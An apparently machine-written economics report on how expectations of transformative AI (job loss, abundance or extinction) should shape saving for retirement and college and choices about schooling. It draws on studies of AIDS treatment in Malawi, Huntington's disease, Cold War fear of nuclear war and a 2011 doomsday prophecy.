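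One in seven American parents has already cut college savings because of fears about AI and jobs, according to *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (Prior, 2026). Still, a Fidelity survey found that 84% of parents had started saving (Almazora, 2026, *Student debt drives parents toward 529 plans, Fidelity finds*). Parents who doubt that their child will go to college can keep saving in a different account. NerdWallet's *Why 2026 Is the Year to Rethink Your College Savings Strategy* relays advice to use both a 529 plan and an ordinary account, and to review the plan in the child's second year of high school. David Blanchett, a retirement researcher quoted by Moneywise, saves for his children in an ordinary account that could pay for college, a house or an emergency. He also thinks parents should secure their own finances first, which matters more if they could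 lose their income to AI before the child turns 18.

### The education trap

A family that has decided on college still has to choose what the child should learn, and rapid progress with an AI tutor can be a misleading guide. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, August 2025) models a school that divides students' time between routine mental work, such as basic coding or data entry, and skills such as negotiation or critical thinking. In the model, AI helps more with teaching the routine work, but employers can also use AI to replace the people who do it, so its wage falls.

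Peterson compares a naive planner with an informed one. The naive planner sees that students now learn skill A faster, but values each skill at the wage it earned before AI spread. The informed planner knows what the skills will earn. Both start with the same timetable, but as AI spreads, the naive planner gives more time to A and the informed planner gives less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that students learn two skills, A and B. Each skill grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and both earn the same wage at first, so students spend half their time on each. Then AI makes teaching A 50% more effective but halves the wage for A. The naive planner, who ignores the wage cut, raises A's share of the timetable to 69%, while the informed planner, who accounts for it, lowers the share to 36%. The naive planner's students earn about 6% less than the informed planner's. Had the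 school kept the original timetable, its students would have earned only 1% less than the informed planner's.

The informed planner teaches less of A only because Peterson assumes that the fall in wages outweighs the gain in teaching. If the wage for A fell by 20% in the example, the best share for A would rise to 59%. The naive planner would then be right to teach more of A, but would still teach too much of it.

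There is only thin evidence that the skills that are easy to teach with AI are also easy to replace with it. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would improve the teaching of 90 skills, and had a language model rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them at work. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.377. Both measures are expectations, so they can't show what will happen to wages. Still, the suggested explanation is plausible: skills with clear steps and checkable answers suit an AI tutor for much the same reasons that they suit an AI worker.

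According to Peterson, students may build persistence by struggling with hard problems, and AI may remove some of that struggle. If so, a school that looks only at test scores will use too much AI, even if it forecasts wages correctly. Peterson adds that pay may stop rising steadily with skill. A little coding may remain useful for checking what AI produces, and experts may still earn a lot, but AI may do the work of people in between for less money. Peterson calls this middle level a "substitution trap". In that case, students do best to stop at the basics or continue until they are experts.

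Training to become an expert takes the longest, however, so it carries the greatest risk that the premium ends before the training does. At a hazard of 13.9% a year, the premium has a 43% chance of ending during a four-year course and a 75% chance of ending during ten years of training. A student who expects transformative AI soon may therefore do better to learn only the basics, even if experts will earn the most for as long as people can earn wages.

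### General and specific skills

Becker distinguishes general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful mainly to the employer that provides it. A machinist who learns the trade in the army can later work for a steel company or an aircraft maker. Employers don't want to pay for general training because a rival could hire the worker afterwards, so workers pay for it themselves through fees or lower wages. Employers are more willing to pay for specific training.

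If AI makes a general skill worthless, the worker who paid for it bears the loss. The employer shares the loss on a skill specific to one company, such as knowing its systems. But if one employer automates, a worker needs general skills to move to another. General skills protect workers best if AI spreads unevenly across companies and occupations, and less if AI becomes able to do the same task everywhere at once, as it could with routine writing or coding.

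An apprenticeship avoids some of these problems. Apprentices earn while they learn, so they give up less pay than full-time students and can accept a higher hazard. They also get early practice, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues found was becoming more valuable. But an apprentice who learns only one trade may find it harder to change occupations than a graduate would.

### A degree or a gift of money

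Parents can also give a child money instead of schooling. The degree costs $45,000 a year, including the student's lost pay. Suppose the parents can afford that full amount and put it into a fund while the child works instead. At 3% interest, the fund reaches about $191,000 after four years and can pay about $8,200 a year for the next 40. The degree pays $27,300 a year, more than three times as much, for as long as the premium lasts.

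But unlike the degree, the fund still pays if wages disappear. Suppose wages either last for the child's whole career or end when the child would have graduated. If they end, the government or relatives provide $15,000 a year.

| Child's yearly income | With the degree | With the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Wages last | $74,300 | $55,200 |
| Wages end | $15,000 | $23,200 |

For a family that cares only about average dollars, the degree is better unless the chance that wages end is above 70%. A risk-averse family should switch to the fund at a much lower probability, because an extra $8,200 means more to someone living on $15,000 than an extra $19,100 does to someone who already has $55,200. The threshold falls to 41% when risk aversion (γ) is 1, 17% when it is 2 and 5% when it is 3. The rule based on the internal rate of return counts every dollar equally, so it makes the degree look safer than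 it is for families who fear displacement.

The threshold depends heavily on what other resources the child would have. With $30,000 a year of support and γ = 3, it rises from 5% to 26%. A family that already has substantial savings for the child can take the higher return on the degree, while a family with nothing else put aside has more reason to choose the fund. In practice, the second family usually doesn't have $191,000 to give, so it must choose between paying $30,000 in fees and investing that amount. Becker notes that young people find it hard to borrow against future earnings, so poorer families already tend to invest less in schooling than richer ones.

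The example is harsher than most futures because wages end on the day the career would begin. A few years of good pay would let a graduate build savings. Money also has risks that a degree doesn't, since a government can tax it and a 22-year-old can waste it. But money can pay for a course later, whereas a graduate can't turn a degree back into money. The prospect of extinction or abundance hardly affects the choice, because the money and the degree would both lose nearly all their value in either case.

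### What schooling brings besides pay

Parents rarely choose a school only for the salary it leads to. Becker counted enjoyment as part of the return on schooling, and Peterson cites research that links schooling to better health, more stable families and more trust in other people. Some of these benefits may come from higher pay, and those would disappear if schooling stopped raising pay. Others, such as friendships, better judgement or a lasting interest in history, would be just as valuable to someone who never had to work.

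These benefits can change the decision. At a hazard of 13.9%, the degree in the worked example loses $49,000. It would break even if the student valued each year at college about $17,000 more than a year at work. Some students would value it that much and others would rather work, so parents have to judge their own child. A student who expects extinction within a few years would still get the enjoyment, but little of the benefit that normally comes later.

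The usual case for spending on young children is that early learning makes later learning easier. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) traces this idea, "skill begets skill", to the economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman. But wages are the most distant reward for early learning. If the wage premium has a 13.9% annual hazard of disappearing, a four-year-old has only an 8% chance that it will still exist when they are 22. Parents who expect transformative AI soon therefore can't justify an expensive preschool by the child's future salary.

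Parents can justify paying for a school if the child is happier there. Swimming lessons, a school with kinder teachers, and a parent who works fewer hours all improve childhood while it is happening, whatever AI does later. So does dropping activities that a child hates and does only to impress a college. Spending some of the college money this way reduces the child's future income if AI doesn't transform the economy, so the amount should depend on how much the family has already saved. Time with a parent requires little spending, but working fewer hours can mean losing a good deal of pay, which a household that fears losing work to AI may want to save while it can.

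## Experiments and natural experiments on life expectancy, saving and schooling

The models predict that people who expect a shorter future will usually save and study less. Nobody can test this with a real threat of extinction, but researchers have followed people whose own chances of survival suddenly changed.

### Saving when people expect to live longer

In the late 1990s about 15% of adults in Malawi had HIV. In 2004 the government began giving out free antiretroviral drugs, which keep people with HIV alive. Nine clinics offered them at first, and nearly 300 did by the end of 2010.

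Baranov and Kohler (2018), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, used this rollout to study 1,379 villagers who were interviewed in 2006, 2008 and 2010 for a long-running survey. The drugs reached local clinics an average of seven months before the 2008 interviews, and the median distance to the nearest supply fell from 27 km to 9 km. They compared changes in behaviour between people living nearer to those clinics and people living farther away. A few kilometres matter there because most people walk or cycle and patients have to keep returning for more drugs.

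In 2006, people near the future supply saved no more than people farther away, and only about a fifth of all respondents had any savings. By 2010, people who lived 5.8 km closer were 10 percentage points more likely to have savings and had saved about 50% more. The ranges in the table allow for sampling error.

| Outcome by 2010 | Effect of living 5.8 km closer | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Has any savings | +10 points | 2 to 18 |
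| The same, allowing for distance to roads, markets and schools | +14 points | 6 to 22 |
| The same, among people known to be HIV-negative | +18 points | 10 to 26 |
| Children's years of schooling | +0.33 | 0.09 to 0.57 |
| Extra schooling for older girls compared with boys | +0.38 | −0.05 to 0.81 |

The villagers had greatly overestimated their risk of dying. In 2006 they put their chance of dying within five years at 39% on average, while life tables gave 10% for people in their late thirties. Baranov and Kohler estimate that living 5.8 km closer to the drugs added about six years to how long people expected to live. They say that each of those years raised the share of income people saved by 0.2 percentage points. But they also put the total rise at 3 to 4 points, or at least 0.5 points per year, so the paper's own figures leave the size of the effect uncertain.

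Better health doesn't explain the result. Only 4% of respondents had HIV, and the effect on savings was at least as large among those who had tested negative. It was also about the same in households with no recent illness or death. Reported earnings didn't rise, and households near the drugs spent less on things other than their children. Relief is harder to rule out, because someone who has stopped worrying about AIDS may save more without working out how many years the money has to last. In earlier work with Daniel Bennett, Baranov and Kohler found that people near the drugs had better mental health and spent more time working on their farms.

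The survey didn't ask about savings before 2006, so Baranov and Kohler had to estimate earlier savings from people's earnings and possessions. By those estimates, people near the clinics had not already begun to save more. The savings measure covers only cash, bank accounts and savings groups. An index of household possessions, including livestock, fell slightly near the clinics, though the evidence for this is weak. Some families may have sold livestock and kept the money, which would raise measured savings without any extra saving.

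We can learn little from this result about saving for retirement, because hardly anyone in rural Malawi retires. For these villagers a longer life means more years of work as well as more years of spending, and Baranov and Kohler point out that in theory this could lead them to save either more or less. They also note that people who can't borrow may save to invest. Some of the new savings may have been for school costs.

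Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, tried to correct Malawians' pessimism about their survival. They paired villages of similar size and randomly chose one from each pair to receive information about mortality. In the chosen villages, people aged 45 and over watched three short videos about why Malawians were living longer. They also saw a sheet showing how many out of ten people of their age and sex would still be alive in five and ten years. A year later, those who received this information owned 1.4 more animals, mostly chickens, than the comparison group, where the average had been 9.3. They also spent about a quarter more on tools, but their money savings did not clearly rise. The analysis covered 1,481 people.

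Chow and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people save more when they expect to live longer. But the participants didn't come to expect longer lives for themselves. After a year, the information had raised their estimate of their own chance of surviving five years by 0.4 percentage points (95% range −2.3 to 3.1). It had raised their estimate for a healthy person of the same age and sex by 4.3 points. Ciancio and colleagues suspect that people bought animals as an investment for others in their household, because they expected those others to live longer and benefit from them, though they have no direct evidence of this.

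The published version, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024), suggests that people didn't change their view of their own chances of survival because they knew things about their health that the statistics left out, and because of traditional beliefs. People who hear a forecast of extinction have less reason to think they are an exception, since good health wouldn't protect them, but they can still doubt the forecast.

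Chow and colleagues cite Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), who found that people in the United States who are pessimistic about their survival save a smaller share of their income, even after controlling for risk attitudes, cognitive ability, and social and economic background. This is only a correlation, because poor health could make people pessimistic and also leave them with less money to save. In that case, changing their beliefs would not change their savings.

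### Schooling when the payoff is shorter

The Malawian children in the table had HIV-negative parents, so their extra schooling didn't come from a parent's recovery. Parents who lived near the drugs also spent about $2.50 more per child on education every three months, when the average was about $3. They didn't spend more on children's clothes, which they probably would have done if they had simply become better off. The extra spending on education appeared only in 2010, after families had time to change their plans.

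Parents who expect to live longer have a reason to pay for school, because their children may support them in old age. To isolate the effect of the child's own life expectancy, Baranov and Kohler compared girls with boys. AIDS had shortened women's lives more than men's, so ending AIDS deaths would add about 3.3 more years to a girl's life expectancy than to a boy's. Among older children living near a source of AIDS drugs, girls gained 0.38 more years of schooling than boys, or 0.12 years for each extra year of life expectancy. The 95% range for the latter figure runs from just below zero to 0.25, and the estimate is valid only if parents had no other reason to start favouring girls.

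A natural experiment in Sri Lanka gives almost the same figure. Deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, which lengthened women's lives but not men's, so Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) could also compare girls with boys. Baranov and Kohler quote their result as 0.11 more years of schooling for each added year of life expectancy, and Chow and colleagues quote it as 3% more schooling. The two figures match if the children averaged a little under four years of school. But for a child in a rich country who expects to get sixteen years of education, 3% is almost half a year, and it isn't obvious which figure to use for that child.

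Better evidence for rich countries comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder whose symptoms usually begin in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same risk and found that those with the mutation completed less education and job training. According to Chow and colleagues, the disease lowers life expectancy to around 60, and people who learned early that they carried the mutation were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learned later.

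The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Oster and colleagues estimate that a 10% shorter life expectancy lowers the share of people who attend college by about 10%. Their working paper of the same title, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), estimated that the same reduction lowers the share who finish college by 4%. If 40% of a group would normally finish and the disease cuts their life expectancy from 80 to 60, the 4% figure implies that about 36% would finish, a drop of 4 points. A bigger drop makes sense for people who learned early, since they could still change their plans, but 30 points is a very large difference.

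The illness itself may account for some of the difference in schooling. Huntington's can affect thinking and mood before doctors diagnose it, which would make studying more difficult however long the student expected to live. Comparing carriers who learned their status early with carriers who learned it late helps, because both groups have the mutation. But people who already feel unwell may get tested sooner.

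A student who expects transformative AI faces a loss similar to that of a student who carries the Huntington's mutation. Suppose Huntington's ends a graduate's career at 45 instead of 65. At 3% interest, a flat college pay premium that starts at 22 is then worth 31% less. If AI instead has a 2.9% chance of ending the premium each year after graduation, which amounts to even odds within 24 years, the premium is worth 35% less. So even a student with that forecast has about as much financial reason to skip college as a carrier does, provided they believe the forecast as firmly as a carrier believes a genetic test.

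### From one person's death to everyone's

The loss of life expectancy from AI can be smaller than a frightening forecast suggests. A thirty-year-old who would otherwise live another fifty years might think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and a 10% chance of killing everyone when it does. AI arrives only once, so their total risk of extinction is about 10%, which lowers their life expectancy by 4.3 years. That is less than the six years that Malawians gained by living 5.8 km closer to the drugs. The loss would be about 19 years if they instead expected AI later, with a 50% chance of arrival within 24 years, but thought it had an 80% chance of killing everyone when it arrived.

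If saving changed by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points for each year of life expectancy, as in Malawi, the first person would save 1 to 3 points less of their income and the second 4 to 13 points less. For a six-year-old who would otherwise live another 75 years, the first forecast lowers life expectancy by 6.8 years. At the Sri Lankan and Malawian rates, the child would get about three-quarters of a year less schooling. These are crude extrapolations from farmers who earned about $81 a year in cash or kind to families with pensions and mortgages, but they suggest that a modest risk of extinction should lead to modest changes in saving and schooling.

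Baranov and Kohler point out that fear of AIDS can be a reason to save, because illness and funerals cost money and the dead leave families behind. The drugs weakened that reason to save but strengthened others, so the rise in savings is the net effect. Extinction would leave no funerals to pay for or families to support, so the risk of extinction might reduce saving by more than an equal risk of one's own death.

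When one carrier of the Huntington's gene stops saving, interest rates, wages and college fees don't change. A household that fears extinction is in a similar position for now, because most people around it don't share its fear. Banks still expect repayment and employers still ask for degrees. But if a whole country stopped saving because it expected extinction, interest rates would rise, and anyone who still saved would earn more. Studies of individuals therefore can't by themselves predict interest rates, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge.

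The bigger difference is how much people trust the news. A genetic test for Huntington's is close to certain, while forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive and may change their minds within months. The Malawians also had first-hand evidence about AIDS. In 2006 the typical respondent knew two people who were sick with it and two who had died of it, and went to about three funerals a month. People have no such evidence about deaths from AI. A household that half trusts a forecast should react about half as much as one that fully trusts it, and many people will trust it less than that.

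Even believable news may not change beliefs for long. Baranov and Kohler cite an earlier study in which Malawians who learned their HIV status changed their beliefs about it only briefly. That study detected no effect on savings. According to *Mortality risk information and health seeking behavior during an epidemic*, a follow-up to the experiment with videos, the message stood out partly because the team built rapport, adapted it to local life and took time to explain it. Most people hear about AI timelines from a headline or a podcast, which may make less of an impression.

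News that people can do nothing about may also have effects that saving models leave out. Ciancio, Kampfen and colleagues (2025), in *Surviving Bad News*, studied Malawians who took HIV tests before treatment was available. An experiment had paid some of them, chosen at random, to collect their results. Six years later, the HIV-positive people who had learned their status were 23 percentage points less likely to be alive than those who hadn't. Despair or fatalism may be the cause. People who fear extinction from AI aren't ill, so nothing suggests that bad news endangers them this much, but they too have no remedy. Some may give up on planning altogether even if their beliefs justify only a small cut in saving.

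Finally, the Malawian savings results come from good news, and bad news need not have an equal and opposite effect. A family with no savings can start to save when it hears it will live longer, but if it hears the opposite, it can't reduce its savings unless someone will lend to it. In a country where four-fifths of people had no savings, a new threat to life might hardly have changed the savings recorded in the same survey.

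### Expecting riches or the loss of a wage

All of these studies concern how long people live, so they can't show whether people spend in advance when they expect to become rich. The saving model treats abundance and extinction almost alike, but people may respond to them differently, because fear of death may make them too anxious to enjoy spending early in the way they might if they expected riches.

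The obvious test is to compare people who know that an inheritance or a pay rise is coming with similar people who expect neither, but the results are easy to misread because some households cannot borrow. Suppose a household earns 1 this year and knows it will earn 3 next year. With no interest and no impatience, it would like to spend 2 each year, so it wants to borrow 1. If no bank will lend to it, it spends only what it earns and appears to have ignored the coming rise. If it had been saving a tenth of its pay, it can stop, but that raises its spending by only 0.1.

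People who expect riches from AI are in much the same position, because a bank won't accept a forecast as security for a loan. They can stop saving and spend what they have, and homeowners can borrow against their house, but they can't spend most of the wealth they expect until it arrives. Heirs may find it easier to borrow, since a lender can at least value the parents' house. An inheritance also makes only the heir richer and leaves prices unchanged, while under AI abundance everyone else gets richer too and interest rates may rise. Even a clear finding that heirs spend early would therefore be only weak evidence about how people respond to expecting wealth from AI.

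The studies of schooling tell us more about how people will respond to losing jobs to AI than the studies of saving do. A student deciding whether to get a degree stands to lose the same wage premium whether their career is cut short by dying early or by being replaced by AI. The Huntington's results are therefore some evidence that young people who expect AI to take graduate jobs will study less. The comparison doesn't hold for saving, because someone who loses their job to AI at 45 still needs money to live on.

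## Saving among people who feared nuclear war or the end of the world

During the Cold War, entire populations had reason to doubt that they would live to spend their savings. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) cites a 1963 poll in which 89% of Americans put their chance of surviving a nuclear war at 50–50 or less, and a 1981 poll in which 76% thought war was likely within a few years. If expecting extinction makes people save less, these fears should have noticeably reduced saving.

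### American saving and the Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* publishes the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to nuclear war, represented by midnight. They set it at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had developed the hydrogen bomb. For most of the mid-1960s it stood at twelve minutes to midnight. Slemrod compared the clock with American private saving, including profits kept by companies, from 1948 to 1979. After controlling for income, wealth and unemployment, he found that a move from twelve minutes to two was associated with a 1.7 percentage point fall in the saving rate, which averaged 10.2% of income over the period.

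Slemrod argues that the Clock is a crude measure and probably understates the effect, because people's fears also change between its moves. But the Clock moved only eight times in those 32 years, so something else could easily have shifted saving at about the same times.

The 1970s fit this pattern poorly, because the Clock stood much further from midnight than in the 1950s, yet Americans saved no more. Slemrod therefore tried multiplying the danger shown by the Clock by the number of Soviet missiles and long-range bombers, since a later war would have killed more people. This version fits the data better and gives much larger effects. At 1979 levels of weaponry, moving the Clock from nine minutes to four would lower the saving rate by 3.9 percentage points. But the Soviet arsenal grew greatly over the period, so anything else that gradually pushed saving down could look like an effect of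 Soviet weapons.

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, also found that saving fell as fear rose when he measured fear by press coverage of nuclear war, but he did not consider the tests conclusive. Russett (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, added a long series of opinion polls and found that fear reduced saving in "much of" the period from 1948 to 1993.

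The 1980s tested the original result. By 1981 the Clock had moved from nine minutes to four, and Slemrod expected this to lower saving by at least 0.8 points. *Why Is U.S. National Saving So Low?* (Summers and Carroll, 1987) shows that private saving did fall, from an average of 7.3% of potential output in 1976–80 to 5.6% in 1981–86. But it had been falling since the early 1970s, and inflation exaggerated the drop. When prices rise quickly, part of the interest people receive only makes up for the shrinking value of their money, but the official figures count all of it as income. In Summers and Carroll's corrected figures, saving fell by only 0.6 points, from 5.1% to 4.5%.

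Hendershott and Peek (1987), in *Private Saving in the United States*, also corrected for other errors, such as treating cars and other durable goods as if people used them up at once. By their measure, saving in 1983–85 was only 5% below its average since 1950, compared with 20% below in the official figures, so there was a much smaller fall that fear of nuclear war could explain. Government deficits caused about half of the drop in *national* saving in the 1980s, but the deficits don't directly affect this comparison because Slemrod's tests concern private saving.

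The end of the Cold War was a harder test of whether fear of nuclear war reduces saving. In 1991 the Clock moved back to seventeen minutes to midnight, which Slemrod had used to represent no threat, yet Americans' personal saving rate fell over the rest of the decade. Rising share prices may have been the reason, since people whose investments are doing well have less need to save. Even so, any effect of fear was too small to distinguish from the effects of ordinary economic causes.

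### Comparing countries

In international polls in the early 1980s, Gallup asked people to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared the share of people in each country who answered 5 or more with private saving in twenty OECD countries from 1981 to 1984. The United States had the highest share, at 54.5%, and Americans saved 9.6% of their income. In Greece, 18.2% answered 5 or more, and people saved 18.9%.

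The table shows how much lower or higher saving was where ten more people in every hundred feared war. The ranges allow for sampling error and are calculated from Slemrod's standard errors.

| Version of the comparison | Difference in saving rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fear alone | −2.5 points | −4.1 to −0.9 |
| Allowing for growth, age structure, pensions and work by older men | −4.1 points | −5.2 to −3.0 |
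| The same, without the United States | −4.3 points | −6.4 to −2.2 |
| The same, with all twenty countries counting equally | −2.2 points | −6.5 to +2.1 |

The first three versions give more weight to larger countries. That makes sense if saving rates differ mainly because of chance differences between households, which average out in a large population. But differences caused by tax laws and national customs don't average out, so there is a good case for weighting countries equally. With equal weights, the effect could easily be zero.

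Three countries also strongly influence the result. The United States and Spain had the most fear and low saving, while Greece had the least fear and high saving. Among the other seventeen, the more fearful countries saved slightly more, weighting each country equally and controlling for nothing else. Leaving out three countries because they fit the theory is not a fair test either, but it shows how little the remaining data support it.

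The other explanations of saving in the comparison were also unstable. Slemrod took them from an earlier study of twelve countries, where all of them mattered. With newer data and more countries, none clearly mattered until he added fear of war. The published version, Slemrod (1990), covers nineteen countries and still gives an estimate of 4.1 points.

### Comparing people

Comparing individuals rules out many other causes of differences in saving, because two Americans interviewed in the same month face the same interest rates and much the same tax laws. Researchers had earlier found signs of a link between fear of nuclear war and saving in a general election survey. Slemrod describes unpublished work by Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey in which, among Americans who saved, those with a greater fear of nuclear war saved less. The same work found no consistent link over time in several advanced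 countries. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, nobody had yet designed a survey specifically to test the idea.

Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 to study whether people were adding to their savings or running them down, how their saving had changed, and how much they planned to save compared with what they were already saving. People who thought nuclear war more likely reported weaker saving on all three measures. The differences were statistically significant and remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

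The psychological controls matter because some people worry about everything. A general worrier might save more in case of illness or unemployment, which would hide an effect of war fears, or save less because planning feels pointless, which would exaggerate it. No short set of survey questions can fully measure temperament, so some of this problem probably remains. Money troubles could also make people gloomier about the world, in which case low saving would cause the fear. Following the same people as their fears rose and fell would help to separate these explanations, but Russett and Slemrod compared different people.

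This is the best of the three designs because it measures fear and saving in the same people. Its results make it more likely that fear of war reduced saving somewhat, but they don't support the large effect found by comparing countries.

### Why the largest estimate is hard to believe

Suppose 10% of people start to fear war and the rest don't change their minds. For average saving to fall by 4.1 percentage points, each person in that 10% would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income. If they had been saving 15%, they would have to stop saving and also borrow or spend old savings equal to 26% of their income every year.

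The other ninety would probably become somewhat more fearful too, so the table shows how much everyone's fear would have to rise to cause each fall in saving. It uses the assumptions of a simple model that Slemrod used to check whether the result from the Clock was plausible. In that model, people earn most of their income in the first half of adult life, savings double over thirty years, and a war before old age kills both the savers and their heirs. Fear here means the perceived chance of such a war, which starts at zero.

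| Fall in saving | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points (the Clock) | 5 points | 11 points | 26 points |
| 4.1 points (ten more fearful people in a hundred) | 13 points | 25 points | 52 points |

The first row is believable for people who don't strongly dislike uneven spending. Slemrod estimates from polls that between a quarter and a half of Americans in the 1950s and 1960s thought nuclear war likely within five years, so the perceived risk could easily have varied by 5 or 11 points. The second row is much harder to believe, because even if the ten people went from ruling out war to being certain of it, the average perceived chance would rise by only 10 points. Some who answered "5" may also have meant only that they had no idea.

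The estimate also doesn't fit later events. Russett and Slemrod report that the share of Americans who put the chance of world war at 50% or more fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If each ten-point fall raised saving by 4.1 points, Americans' saving rate would have risen by about 9 points, roughly doubling, but no such rise occurred. The fearful countries probably also differed in other ways that affected saving.

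### A war that some people would survive

Slemrod's model assumes that nuclear war leaves no survivors, so fear can only reduce saving. But if people could survive, as in the disasters Barro studied, they would badly need money afterward. Suppose someone gives themselves a 50% chance of surviving a war and expects survivors to live on 40% of what they spend now. With γ = 2, a dollar would be worth 6.25 times as much to them after the war. They should save more if they expect to keep more than 32% of their savings, and less if they expect to keep under 32%. If they put their chance of survival at only 10%, they should save less even if their savings would be safe.

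Most Americans were pessimistic enough about surviving a nuclear war that saving less made sense. But Slemrod warns that "world war" may have meant different things in different countries and languages, so the polls may measure fear of different kinds of war.

People who expect a shorter future can also respond in ways that a saving rate doesn't capture. Slemrod mentions that they might plan to retire earlier or build a bomb shelter. Someone who wants ten years of retirement before the end has to save faster until they stop work, even though they need less money in total.

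If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to need savings, so an equal risk of it should reduce saving more than the risk of nuclear war did. But people who fear AI may also expect it to make them rich or take their jobs, and the Cold War studies didn't measure how people respond to those prospects.

### Followers of a doomsday prophecy

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that on May 21, 2011, God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer until the world was destroyed on October 21. Money would then be useless to both groups. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, therefore measured how firmly Camping's followers believed this by offering them money to be paid after May 21.

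In the two weeks before May 21, the researchers recruited 23 of Camping's followers outside his Bible study and 29 Seventh-day Adventists at a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but they don't claim to know when it will come. Each person saw fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and privately circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 immediately. Coin tosses decided whether the choice would count. If it did, the researchers drew a ball. They paid that amount by post-dated cheque if the person had circled it and $5 at once if not, so nobody could gain by misstating their preferences.

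The typical Adventist was willing to wait for $7. One of Camping's followers would have waited for $200. The rest turned down every amount below $500, and nearly all turned down $500 too.

If the followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, a dollar promised in four weeks was worth about 71 cents to them, provided the world still existed. Followers who preferred $5 now to $500 then must have thought they had at most a 1.4% chance of being able to spend the $500, which means they were at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy. Some may have doubted that the researchers would pay, though the Adventists dealt with the same researchers and showed no such doubt.

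Augenblick and colleagues also varied the cost of acting on the belief. For some people the choice had a 50% chance of counting, and for others 6%. An ordinary person who insisted on the $5 would give up about $37 on average in the first case and less than $5 in the second. The followers chose the same way in both cases. Larger sums might have changed some minds, and with 23 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. About half of those approached declined to take part after reading the consent form.

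Turning down a possible $500 is a much smaller decision than spending one's life savings. Several followers told the researchers that they were making bigger decisions because of the prophecy, and the press reported people emptying bank accounts and winding down businesses, but the experiment didn't measure this. It does show that people will give up real money in private for a belief about the end of the world, so the followers weren't just saying they believed it to fit in.

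Within hours of May 21 passing, followers on an online message board were proposing that Camping had misinterpreted the time and that the end would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that midnight passed, someone pointed out that they had not accounted for daylight saving time, which might allow another hour. They kept moving the date until Camping announced on May 23 that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. A household that keeps postponing saving because it expects AI soon could make the same mistake over a longer period.

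In another respect, people who expect transformative AI are more like the Adventists, who on average gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming in their lifetime. That chance was spread over decades, so they saw almost no risk in the next four weeks and their choices looked normal. Even someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, and thinks money will be worthless afterwards, should see only about a 1% chance of it arriving in the next four weeks. The typical Adventist asked for $7, and this person should ask for less than ten cents more. For money due in ten years, they should ask for about four times as much as someone who doesn't expect AI, so a test of their beliefs would need to offer payments many years away.

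## What households, students and AI researchers do now

A few people who expect transformative AI have said publicly what they do with their money. Surveys cover many more people, but they focus on a narrower worry, losing a job to AI.

### Soares and Musk

Soares thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. In the interview Gioino reports, he compares his confidence to being sure he would lose a chess game to the champion Magnus Carlsen without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. In a 2025 book, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that today's methods would give a superintelligent AI goals its makers never intended, and that it would almost certainly kill everyone. Soares doesn't think this is inevitable, and he works to prevent it. He also says he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", so he is planning for extinction rather than job loss.

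A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is a hazard of 6.9% a year. If that hazard stayed constant, someone thirty years from retirement would have a 12.5% chance of reaching it. In the two-period example with no pension, that person should still save 22% of the normal amount if γ = 1 and 67% if γ = 3.

Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, replies that people who stop contributing lose their employer's match, and invites readers to try living on the average retiree's Social Security payment of $2,095 a month. Suppose someone earning $60,000 skips ten years of 6% contributions, which their employer would have matched at 50 cents per dollar. At a 5% annual return, they would have about $68,000 less at the end of the ten years, a third of it from the missed match.

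But Social Security also makes Soares's choice easier to defend. The average payment is 42% of a $60,000 salary. With a pension that large and a 12.5% chance of needing savings, the household in the two-period example should save nothing if γ is 1 or 2, and about a fifth of the normal amount if γ is 3. Soares's position is weaker because it leaves out displacement. If AI eliminated his wages but everyone survived, he would need the savings he didn't make, perhaps long before retirement age.

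Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that people shouldn't worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk expects AI to be smarter than all humans combined by 2030 and robots eventually to outnumber people. Enough would then be produced for everyone to have whatever they wanted, and living standards would no longer depend on wages or savings. He also expects people without savings to get better medical care within five years than anyone can get now.

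The forecast doesn't cover how families with no shares or wages would get their part of this wealth. Musk himself warns that a high universal income might come with social unrest. By his dates, someone who retires in eight years may have to wait another twelve for abundance.

AI could also disappoint. A commentary in TribLive describes a future in which data centres don't pay off, the stock market falls and stays down for years, and the government collects less tax while still owing people their benefits. Shares and state pensions would then both look unreliable, so a household that relied on Social Security instead of saving could be in trouble.

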